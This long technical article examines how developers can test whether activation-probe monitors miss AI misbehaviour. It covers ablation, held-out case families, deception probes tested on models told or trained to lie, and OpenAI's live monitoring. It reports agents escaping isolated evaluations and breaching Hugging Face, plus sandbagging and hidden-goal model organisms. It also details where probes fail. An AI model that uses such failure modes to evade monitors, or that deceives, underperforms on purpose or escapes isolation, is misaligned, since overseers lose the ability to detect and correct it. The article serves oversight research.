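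Removing less makes the effect on the model easier to interpret. Belrose's team used two methods, INLP and LEACE, to erase information about parts of speech from BERT, a Google language model from 2018. INLP removed 360 dimensions from a layer and still didn't erase the information completely, while LEACE removed 17. The methods also led to different conclusions about where the model uses the information, because INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11.

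Later layers can rebuild what an earlier ablation removed, so erasing at the monitored layer alone may not be enough. Belrose and colleagues erased information at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to activations that the previous ones had changed. In Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, erasing part-of-speech information this way raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random subspaces of the same size had no visible effect. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, so relying on it would have greatly exaggerated how much the model uses parts of speech.

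LEACE guarantees equal class averages, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages don't make every linear score useless for ranking. Suppose every harmless case scores 0, while 90% of positives score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both classes average 0, so the guarantee holds, but the score has a ROC-AUC of 0.9. The information can also survive within subgroups. Ravfogel's team warned that after erasure, a person's gender might be unreadable across all professions but still readable among nurses. A developer should therefore measure the ROC-AUC of new probes after erasure, both overall and within each case family.

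### Information the model does not use

If the developer erases the signal so thoroughly that no new probe can find it, and the behaviour continues, the model may have another pathway. It may also never have used the signal, even though a probe could read it.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) separated the two questions in *Amnesic Probing*. They used INLP to erase grammatical information from BERT's final layer, then measured how well BERT predicted words. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions.

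| Information | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where phrases begin | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could tell where phrases begin far more accurately than always guessing the more common answer (59%), but erasing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Erasing part-of-speech information did much more damage than the random control, so BERT evidently uses it. Erasing grammatical relations also did damage, but removing 738 random directions did almost as much, so this result is less convincing.

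These results apply only to what happens after the erasure. BERT might use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest. The results also depend on the task, and the table covers only words that BERT could see in its input. When the team hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases begin or where they end lowered accuracy by about 1 point.

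Several studies from 2026 report the same separation, in newer models, between what a probe detects and what affects the model's answers. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) concerns Minerva-7B, which sometimes states a falsehood even though its activations contain the right answer. A probe distinguished true premises from false ones with an accuracy of 0.77. Ablating the probe's direction restored the right answer on none of 25 prompts, while ablating the direction of the false answer restored it on 11. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), ablating the features most aligned with a truth probe changed the probe's reading a lot but had little effect on the model's answers. Features that the model also used had far more influence.

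A monitor can use a signal that the model itself doesn't use, provided the signal keeps accompanying the behaviour. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that it always will. The researchers found features in Llama-3.2-1B that contributed to a probe's score but not to the model's output, and others that contributed only to the output. Ablating the first group never changed the predicted word, while ablating the second always changed it but left the probe's score close to normal. A monitor built on such a probe could therefore give the same score whether or not the model went on to produce the behaviour. Because the researchers caused these changes themselves, the experiment doesn't show how often the score and the output diverge in ordinary use.

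### Comparing a circuit with the full model

A developer who has traced the components behind a signal can test whether they account for the whole behaviour. Wang and colleagues did this by removing the same heads from their circuit and the full model, and they call the criterion *completeness*. For a circuit $C$, a model $M$ and any set of parts $K$ within the circuit, the *incompleteness score* is

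$$\big|\,F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\,\big|$$

where $F$ measures performance and $\setminus K$ means "with $K$ removed". The score should be small for every choice of $K$.

For example, suppose either of two pathways, A and B, is enough to give a logit difference of 3, and a researcher's circuit includes only A. With nothing removed, the circuit and the model both give 3. Removing A reduces the circuit's logit difference to 0 but leaves the model's at 3, so the incompleteness score is 3.

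A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to try every $K$, so Wang's team sampled them. They compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup name movers and the heads that lower the right name's score. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the fuller circuit's was off by 0.46. But removing random sets of heads, or whole types of head, showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. When the team searched for the worst sets, both circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores, so a good result on random sets is weak evidence of completeness.

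Gong and colleagues used the criterion to check their method for finding backups. Adding the eight heads it ranked highest to an incomplete circuit for the Mary-and-John task cut the incompleteness score by about half, from 0.47 to 0.24.

Other researchers use the word "completeness" differently. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), it means the share of the model's performance that remains after the researcher ablates the whole circuit:

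$$\text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A complete circuit scores 0 on this measure. In the example with two pathways, the circuit containing only A scores 1, the worst result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses a scale on which values near 1 are good. The paper reports 75 circuits in Pythia models, and ablating them reduced accuracy to 0% in 69 cases and to 0.44% in the other six. A badly damaged model would also score 0%, so results like this should be compared with those from ablating random sets of the same size.

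*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that a set of 79 attention heads, on its own, kept about 60% of the model's margin in favour of the right answer. A set of 189 heads did better than the intact model, presumably because the parts outside that set work against the right answer on balance. The researchers also consider whether the heads do the same job on prompts that weren't used to select them, which is the kind of completeness most relevant to coverage.

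The type of ablation also affects these results. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that mean ablation leads to much more complete circuits than activation patching. One likely reason is that patching between two similar prompts leaves everything they share intact, so a circuit can score well without the components that supply the shared information.

None of these measures can find an alternative pathway that is inactive on the test prompts. If B does nothing on those prompts, removing A stops the behaviour in both the circuit and the model, so the incompleteness score is zero. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* acknowledges that a different set of prompts might have revealed the backup it failed to find.

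### Ablating the direction on missed cases

An alternative pathway is easier to recognise in missed cases, where the model produced the behaviour without any intervention but the monitor's score was low. The developer needs to find these cases independently of the monitor, for instance by having people label a sample of outputs. The developer then ablates the monitored direction separately in the flagged and missed cases.

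As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there are 1,000 positives and the monitor flags 940.

| Cases | Number | Behaviour persists after ablation | Behaviour persists after a random change of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 940 | 329 (35%) | 912 (97%) |
| Missed | 60 | 59 (98%) | 59 (98%) |
| All | 1,000 | 388 (39%) | 971 (97%) |

The behaviour depends heavily on the signal only in the flagged cases, although the last row could be read as showing this for all cases. Removing the signal barely changes the behaviour in the 60 missed cases. Even allowing for chance in such a small group, the behaviour would probably persist in more than 91% of cases like them.

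Given this pattern, an alternative pathway was probably enough to produce the behaviour in these 60 cases without the monitored signal. A backup that starts only after an intervention can't explain the pattern, because the model had already produced the behaviour in all 60 cases before anyone intervened. If a weak version of the monitored signal had been causing the behaviour, removing it should have made the behaviour rarer.

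The ablation adds less to this argument than one might expect from the 98% figure. Suppose the signal is normally 0 on harmless prompts and the monitor's threshold is 5. If the signal is already 0 in a missed case, setting it to 0 changes nothing, so the behaviour will persist. The informative cases are those just below the threshold, where the signal is, say, 4. If the behaviour had stopped in most of them, the model was probably using its usual pathway with a weaker signal, and the developer could catch more cases by lowering the threshold. If the behaviour persists, it could still normally depend on the signal, with self-repair compensating for the signal's removal. Missed cases with no signal are therefore worth reporting separately from those just below the threshold.

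Before concluding that an alternative pathway exists, the developer should rule out simpler explanations. The labels may be wrong. If a classifier mistook 60 harmless answers for harmful ones, the ablation would leave most of them unchanged and the classifier would mislabel them again. The developer can check this by reading all 60 answers. The signal may also be strong at a token or layer that the monitor doesn't read, which the developer can check by scoring more activations.

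The model may also use the same pathway but represent the signal differently, for example because the request is in another language or because another SAE feature has absorbed the monitored one. This is harder to exclude. To test it, the developer can identify the attention heads and MLPs that produce the signal in flagged cases, then ablate them in the missed cases. If the behaviour stops there too, and ablating random components of the same kind doesn't stop it, the missed cases probably share the pathway and the monitor needs a better probe. If the behaviour continues, an alternative pathway is more likely.

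The 329 flagged cases that remained after the ablation are not misses, regardless of which pathway produced them. The table below lists the main interpretations of each result.

| Result | Likely reading | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation stops the behaviour in flagged cases, and random changes don't | The model uses the signal in these cases | Whether it uses the signal in others |
| Random changes of equal size also stop the behaviour | The ablation damages the model | Whether the model uses the signal |
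| The behaviour persists in flagged cases, and a new probe still finds the information | The erasure was incomplete | Whether the behaviour would survive full erasure |
| The behaviour persists in flagged cases, and no new probe finds the information | The signal is unused, or another pathway makes up for it | Whether that pathway ever acts alone |
| The model keeps working when the same removal stops the circuit | The circuit omits a pathway that can act on these prompts | Whether the monitor misses any cases |
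| Ablation stops the behaviour in missed cases | The usual pathway is active with a weak signal | How many false alarms a lower threshold would cause |
| Ablation has no effect in missed cases | There may be an alternative pathway | Labelling errors, or a signal in another place or form |

Ablations do not change the monitor's estimated recall of 94% in the example or make it a measure of coverage. These experiments would not have detected a pathway that none of the 1,000 positives used.

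### When several explanations fit

Even a perfect set of results may not identify how a model produces a behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The team ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and found that 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in those 85 circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found 45,543 interpretations consistent with the activations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

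The researchers also worked in the other direction. They started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps, including when they changed those steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the neurons. The researchers call this problem *non-identifiability*, meaning that the accepted tests can't single out one explanation.

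Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which gives some hope for language models, since they learn many tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from language models, but they argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models has to show why.

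The 85 circuits come from a network with six hidden neurons, so they overlap heavily, and each one runs only after the researchers have deleted the rest of the network. They therefore shouldn't be counted as 85 separate pathways. The result still shows that finding one circuit that performs perfectly doesn't rule out others, so a monitor may not cover a behaviour even if its signal belongs to a circuit that explains that behaviour.

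*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests whether two models work in the same way without choosing an explanation of how they work. The method changes components that don't matter for the task and compares the models' internal representations. On the Mary-and-John task, models from the same family (GPT-2 or Pythia) were much more alike than models from different families, which agrees with earlier circuit studies. Sun and Toneva also used the method to compare different tasks within GPT-2. A developer might adapt it to compare flagged cases with missed ones, though it would first need testing on cases whose pathways are known.

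Non-identifiability is less of a problem for monitoring than for science, because a developer doesn't need to know which explanation is true if they all predict the same monitor scores. This can be checked on all four XOR inputs, but a language model can receive endlessly many inputs, and two explanations that predict the same scores on a thousand test prompts may predict different scores on the next one. A developer who wants to know whether the model can copy a bomb recipe as well as recall one would learn more from a few prompts with a recipe pasted in than from another thousand ablations on prompts without one.

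## Testing coverage on kinds of cases the monitor was not built from

A developer can also look for silent misses without changing anything inside the model. The developer sorts the known positives into *case families*, groups of examples that share a form, a setting or a suspected pathway, then trains the monitor without one family, tests it on that family, and repeats this for each of the others. The results suggest how the monitor would do on a kind of case that nobody thought to include.

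### Leaving out one family at a time

Let $F_k$ be the positives in family $k$, and $M_{-k}$ the monitor trained without that family. The held-out recall is

$$r_{-k} = \frac{\text{number of cases in } F_k \text{ that } M_{-k} \text{ flags}}{\text{number of cases in } F_k}$$

The developer also has to leave out the harmless cases that match the family. If harmless pasted documents stay in the training set after the harmful ones are removed, the probe may learn that pasted documents are harmless. The developer has to set the threshold on other data too.

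Here is an invented example for a monitor of harmful requests.

| Family | Recall, trained on all five | Recall, trained without this family |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Other language | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Role-play | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Several messages | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Pasted document | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.72 |

The deployed monitor would train on all five families. If real cases all belonged to these families and resembled the test cases, coverage would be a weighted average of 0.97, 0.96, 0.94, 0.93 and 0.95, so it could not fall below 0.93, whatever the mix. This is a good reason to report the worst family's recall, since coverage could fall below the average.

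The held-out figures describe how the monitor performs on families missing from the list. The average of 0.72 gives little indication of how badly it can do on a single family. The monitor would have missed 88% of pasted documents if nobody had thought of them, and it could do just as badly on the next family that nobody has thought of.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested probes for malicious prompts, such as jailbreaks and instructions hidden in emails, on datasets left out of training. It treated each of 18 datasets as a family, merging two that were nearly identical. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had a ROC-AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets, and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Fomin works for a security vendor, but the results count against probes as much as for them.

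This is partly because eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could get the label right by recognising the source. A classifier trained to identify the source from SAE features was right 96.6% of the time. But single-label datasets don't explain the whole gap, because it was also present, at 12.5 points, on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

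Fomin also gives a way to find the features responsible. For each dataset, he trains the classifier without it and divides each feature's new weight by its usual weight. A feature's score is its lowest ratio across the datasets. For example, a feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.2 when one dataset is missing scores 0.1, so its usefulness depends heavily on that dataset. Between 28% and 44% of the top SAE features depended on particular datasets by this measure.

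*Latent Undertow* (2026) repeated the test with 29 datasets and several probe designs. In ordinary cross-validation, accuracy varied by about 0.01 between rounds, but its standard deviation was 0.25 to 0.30 when whole datasets were left out. The choice of dataset mattered far more than the design of the probe, so developers who compare probe designs on a single mixed test set are probably working on the smaller problem.

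### Grouping by form, setting or mechanism

The test can reveal a weakness only if the grouping separates the cases the monitor handles badly from the rest. Suppose a monitor catches 98% of deceptive chat answers and 42% of deceptive actions by agents, in both English and Japanese. If each language has equal numbers of the two kinds of case, grouping by language gives a recall of 70% for both languages, which suggests a uniformly mediocre monitor. Grouping by setting shows that the monitor catches nearly all the deceptive chat answers but misses most of the deceptive agent actions.

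*Surface form* includes language, length and layout. It is the easiest grouping to make, because a developer can often vary the form automatically. Form sometimes matters a great deal, as the Gemini probes' failures on long prompts showed. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) tested probes meant to detect whether a model is taking a test or doing real work. When the researchers put a real-use context into the format of a benchmark question, the standard probe classified it as a test more than 94% of the time at every layer they tried. Probes trained on pairs that separated format from context did learn to distinguish tests from real use.

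Other changes of form do not make detection worse. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with a ROC-AUC of 1.000. A developer who grouped lies only by language might conclude from this result that the probe detects lies in general, even though the test varied only the language.

Grouping by *setting* means sorting cases by where and why the behaviour happens, such as lying to a customer under pressure or hiding a side task from an employer. This takes more work because someone has to invent or find each setting, but it is closer to what a developer wants to know, since new uses of a product bring new settings.

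Grouping by *mechanism*, such as with the clusters described earlier, would separate pathways most directly. But it is the least dependable of these groupings, and Rai and colleagues do not settle how to assign a new example to a cluster. The developer also must not define the groups by the monitored signal itself, because a group of "cases where the signal is weak" would have low recall by construction.

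For most monitors, it makes sense to start with settings, vary the surface form within each one, and use clusters to look for families of cases that people have overlooked.

### Deception probes on unfamiliar lies

Deception is a hard test of this approach because researchers usually train probes on lies that are easy to produce but want them to catch lies that are hard to produce. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, paired simple factual statements with instructions to be honest or dishonest, then trained a linear probe to distinguish the two conditions using the model's activations. This training data amounts to one family of cases. As *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes, they then tested the probe in scenarios where the model deceives spontaneously.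 In one, the model plays a trading bot that can trade on an insider tip, against company policy, and then has to answer its boss's questions about the trade.

They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores a response by averaging its token scores, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the harmless responses. Long responses contribute more tokens to that pool than short ones, so the threshold may not flag 1% of harmless responses. With the threshold corrected, recall on a set of role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

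Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, groups lies by what they are about and why the model tells them. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes some of these groups. In one, the model has to convince the user that it is human, or otherwise misrepresent itself. In another, researchers have trained the model to know the user's gender and keep it secret. A third contains biology and computer security questions whose correct answers would help someone do harm, and the model may answer wrongly on purpose. Kretschmar's team tested probes like Apollo's and a classifier based on the model's answers to unrelated questions. According to Cooney and colleagues' summary of the results, both performed close to chance in many of the settings.

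A pooled score can hide such a failure almost completely. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.98 on Llama-3.3-70B. Of the 2,928 deceptive responses in the test, 2,806 followed an instruction to deceive and 122 were spontaneous. The detector separated the instructed lies from honest answers almost perfectly and barely detected the spontaneous ones. If it had a ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the instructed lies and 0.5 on the others, the pooled figure would be

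$$\frac{2806}{2928} \times 1.0 + \frac{122}{2928} \times 0.5 = 0.979$$

So a reported 0.98 is compatible with complete failure on the kind of lie that a developer would most like to catch.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built families intended to break the probes. They had models answer factual questions while playing 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the simplest version of the test, every false answer came with a character prompt and every true one with a normal prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The team then placed both answers under the same character prompt. In a separate test, the correct answer broke an instruction. For example, the user asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)" as more truthful than "[11]".

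These are the ROC-AUCs of five probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Apollo) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| One yes-or-no question about being a helpful AI | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
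| Facts, including true answers that break an instruction | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A value of 0.03 means the probe nearly always ranked the false answer as more truthful. The probes had partly learned to detect whether the model was following instructions, which usually coincides with honesty in their training data. Any of the first three probes could seem like a decent lie detector when tested on the version with different prompts.

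The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. The team designed its training data to remove the confusion that the instruction test checks for, so its perfect score on that test is not a held-out result. Its 0.98 on the characters is better evidence, because the probe was never trained on them. Still, passing known tests doesn't rule out other confusions. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the instruction test and two similar ones, but scored 0.17 when both answers came under the same character prompt.

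### Why known examples of deception are scarce

All these results depend on knowing which cases are deceptive. Researchers can label a harmful request from its text, but whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers currently lack examples they can label with confidence. The paper is about *strategic* deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.

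It is hard to tell whether a model is misleading people strategically or by reflex. A stick insect misleads birds without trying to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be doing something equally simple. To tell the difference, researchers have to change the circumstances and see whether the model's behaviour changes as it would if the model were following a strategy.

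Role-play is another problem. One public test casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents and has a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins, which suggests it treated the prompt as fiction. The insider-trading test has the same weakness, since it also gives the model a character to play.

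A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith's team told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. So a test that counted "I am Qwen" as a lie might be mislabelling a sincere statement.

Some models do not produce the behaviour being tested, even when instructed to. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) dropped a planned dataset of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, because too few of the models followed the instruction to underperform.

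The resulting labelling errors can be large enough to change a conclusion. When Cooney's team had another model check the harmful-question family in Liars' Bench, its labels differed on 34% of the supposed lies. If the checker were right every time, a perfect lie detector would appear to have a recall of 66%. The checker surely makes mistakes too, but a developer who saw a recall of 66% could easily spend months looking for a missing pathway that doesn't exist.

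Researchers can get cleaner labels by keeping only the cases where the model's written reasoning reveals the lie. Smith and colleagues think this works for current models, but it excludes every lie that the model doesn't write about. If those lies arise through a different pathway, the measured recall won't show how well the monitor catches them.

### Models trained to lie

Researchers can train a model to deceive instead of waiting for one to do it. They call the trained model a *model organism*, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. It gives them as many positive examples as they want, and they know what they trained it to do.

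Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known early use of such models to test a probe. Its probe, described earlier, separated safe from dangerous behaviour with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. The obvious objection is that the training created the signal. Training a model on thousands of examples to misbehave whenever it sees a trigger may produce one strong, easily detected signal, and a model that came to deceive its developers in some other way might have nothing like it. Smith and colleagues ask whether the sleeper agents were deceiving strategically or only executing a conditioned reflex. The probe's later results give the objection some support. A version of the probe, shown in the fourth row of the table above, scored 0.55 and 0.33 on the role-play lies, although Anthropic didn't design it for those.

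The usual reply is that nobody has a supply of natural cases with known labels, so the alternative is often no test. Researchers can also check whether the training taught a model more than a fixed response. Cooney's team trained models to believe that the user was female (or male) and to deny knowing it. They then asked the models to translate sentences such as "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. The models built on Qwen 3.6 27B used the gender from their training in 78% of such cases, although the translation tasks weren't part of that training. This suggests that they had something like a belief about the user's gender, and that denying it was something like lying.

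Cooney's team found that probes did worse on trained models than on models that were only told to lie, the opposite of what we would expect if training made lies artificially easy to read. They trained 13 model organisms with seven hidden behaviours, including fabricating citations and underperforming on maths, and fitted new detectors to each. In the medians below, balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest answers left unflagged.

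| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | ROC-AUC, told to lie | ROC-AUC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A language model that read the organisms' reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But it had an advantage, because the team had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

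The Apollo-style probe had an ROC-AUC of 0.75, so its scores still carried some information about the lies, but the threshold set on ordinary chat was nearly useless. A detector that catches 5% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.52.

To separate the effect of training from the effect of the kind of lie, Cooney's team also told an ordinary model to keep the user's gender secret, using the same instructions that had produced the training data. The Apollo-style probe was at chance on this model too, so its failure came from the kind of lie. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on this model, so its worse performance on the trained model probably came from the training.

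A monitor's failure on a purpose-trained model is therefore more informative than a success. If the labels are right, a failure proves that the monitor misses at least one way of producing the behaviour, while a success shows only that it can detect the pathway this training installed.

### Whether newer probes have narrowed the gap

In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues collected 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Half of the transcripts contain a statement that contradicts something the model had already read or plainly knows. The researchers trained probes on these transcripts and tested them on AI agents instructed to carry out a hidden side task. On the sabotage benchmark SHADE-Arena, their best probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. When both were set to a 1% false positive rate,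 one of the probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of a large Qwen model's sabotage steps than the main language-model monitor did.

The test cases here differ from the training data much more than they did for the earlier probes. Performance kept rising as the team added training data, but each smaller training set drew equally from all 28 families, so the experiment shows the value of more examples rather than more families. The team set the thresholds using the test episodes themselves, which an operator couldn't do in advance. To avoid false alarms on the longer episodes in a second benchmark, the team also had to ask the agent specifically about a "hidden side task", which requires knowing what to look for.

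The team also used eight models trained to hide a goal, seven of them from Cooney's study. The median ROC-AUC across the eight was 0.908. Five models scored between 0.904 and 0.997, the two that concealed the user's gender scored 0.81 and 0.83, and the one that underperformed at maths scored 0.63. The median is well above those in Cooney's study, but the extra training data may not be the reason. A baseline that uses no probe, and instead compares how likely the model is to admit or deny having lied, had a median of 0.913. The team also kept only lies that a reader of the model's reasoning had flagged and honest answers that the reader had not flagged.

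Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the maths model may not have believed it had the hidden goal when they asked, so its denials may not have been lies. In support of this explanation, the monitor's ROC-AUC rose to 0.93 when they put an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation. But developers have reason to be wary of using this explanation as a general defence, because any miss can be explained by saying that the model didn't believe what it seemed to believe. If the monitor's purpose is to find models that deliberately underperform, it missed one whether or not the model's denials were lies.

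The most natural test used Chinese models that had not been specially trained for the experiment, and asked them questions on which they often repeat their government's position. On all but the smallest model, the probes separated false answers from truthful ones with a ROC-AUC of at least 0.98. This figure applies to clear cases, because the test left out answers that the judge found only partly false.

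The gap has therefore narrowed for sabotage done on instruction and for political falsehoods, and less clearly for trained hidden goals. Von Klinski's results from a month earlier show that widely cited probes still fail badly on role-play, in models of up to 70 billion parameters. They don't show whether the newer probes would also fail. A developer still has to run the test on the families of cases that matter for its own product.

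### How many cases each family needs

A family with few cases can make a poor monitor look perfect. If the true miss rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 30 cases, $p$ is 9.5%. A developer who sees no misses in 30 cases can't rule out that the monitor misses nearly one in ten. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives almost the same figure. The table shows how many cases are needed to support a stronger claim.

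| Claim at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Misses at most 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Misses at most 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Misses at most 1% | 299 | 473 |

These numbers apply to one family. If a developer tested 30 cases from each of ten families and found no misses, the 300 results would support a claim of a miss rate of at most 1% for that particular mix, but not for any single family. To claim at most 1% for every family, with 95% confidence that all ten claims hold, the developer would need about 528 cases from each family with no misses.

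Small families also exaggerate the worst result. If the monitor's true recall is 90% in all ten families and each family has 30 cases, there is about an even chance that at least one will show a recall of 80% or lower by luck. The developer should retest the worst family on new cases before concluding that it has a separate pathway.

The cases also have to be independent, and paraphrases usually aren't. If a developer writes 30 scenarios and generates ten versions of each, and the monitor always classifies all ten versions the same way, the 300 cases count as only 30 and the bound is again 9.5%.

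When positives are scarce, it may be better to save most of them for testing. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) argues that probes can be trained with very few positives, although attention probes ranked spam less well when harmless emails made up most of the training data.

Testing more cases per family can't make up for testing few families. *Residual Community Prototypes Under-Reject Held-Out Malware Families in FCG-MFD* (2026), a study of malware detection, compared two methods on five held-out families and counted each family as one observation. Even if one method had won on all five, the smallest p-value the test could give was 2/32, or 0.0625, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

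The formula for cases also applies to families of cases. A monitor that succeeds on all ten families left out of its training could still fail on up to 26% of new families. With 28 families, the limit is 10%. Both limits assume that new families resemble a random draw from the same source as the old ones, which is optimistic when the developer thought of all the old ones. The monitor would have to succeed on 299 left-out families to support a claim that it fails on at most 1% of new ones, so developers also have to look for missing families by auditing real traffic.

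## Estimating misses in live traffic

An operator can check every case a monitor flags and count how many are real, but can't tell from that count how many real cases the monitor missed. If reviewers confirm 850 flagged cases in a month, the monitor may have caught nearly every occurrence or only one in ten. Operators can't rely on discovering misses later, because many are never discovered and others take a long time to find. A model made by Anthropic sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and the company didn't detect this until 28 September, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), which cites The Hacker News.

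A better way is to review a random sample of the traffic the monitor did not flag. Every missed case is then equally likely to be sampled, whichever pathway produced it. Unlike a developer sorting test cases into families, the operator doesn't have to guess what the missed cases look like.

### OpenAI's 5% sample

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system that includes such a sample. The system has four layers, the first of which consists of activation probes. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as many problems as possible, accepting some false alarms. When the probes flag something, a language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use. If this reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive workloads, a further stage compares the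 transcript with network logs and other outside evidence before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag. It does this because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, according to the technology site Diario TI (2026). Misalignment here means conduct that departs from what the company expects, such as deceiving people or acting without authorisation.

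Some traffic skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer. It comes from internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and from the reinforcement learning runs that train OpenAI's most advanced models. NDTV Profit gives the reason as "the sensitivity of the probes", which is ambiguous. The probes might flag so much of this traffic that they save the reviewer no work, or they might not be sensitive enough for it. Either way, any misses in this traffic are the reviewer's, and the 5% sample does not measure them.

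OpenAI could use the sample to estimate how much the probes miss in the rest of the traffic, but Diario TI notes that the post gives no detection rates. IT Brief Australia reported that the company acknowledged in March 2026 that it couldn't yet confidently measure false-negative rates on open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests.

OpenAI did publish the result of a replay. In July 2026, its agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running in that evaluation, but the company later ran its strengthened monitors on the recorded behaviour. In the replay, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is OpenAI's own reconstruction,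 and Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent validation.

The replay is weak evidence about misses for other reasons too. OpenAI already knew about the incident when it strengthened the monitors, so it was not a held-out case. It was also only one incident, and even if it had been drawn at random from all such incidents, one success in one attempt would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 95%, by the formula in the previous section. Finally, the replay tested the whole system, so it doesn't measure the probes' recall.

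OpenAI also reports that in September the monitors caught a model in training that had reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. They flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. This shows how fast the system can work when it raises a flag.

### Calculating misses from an audit

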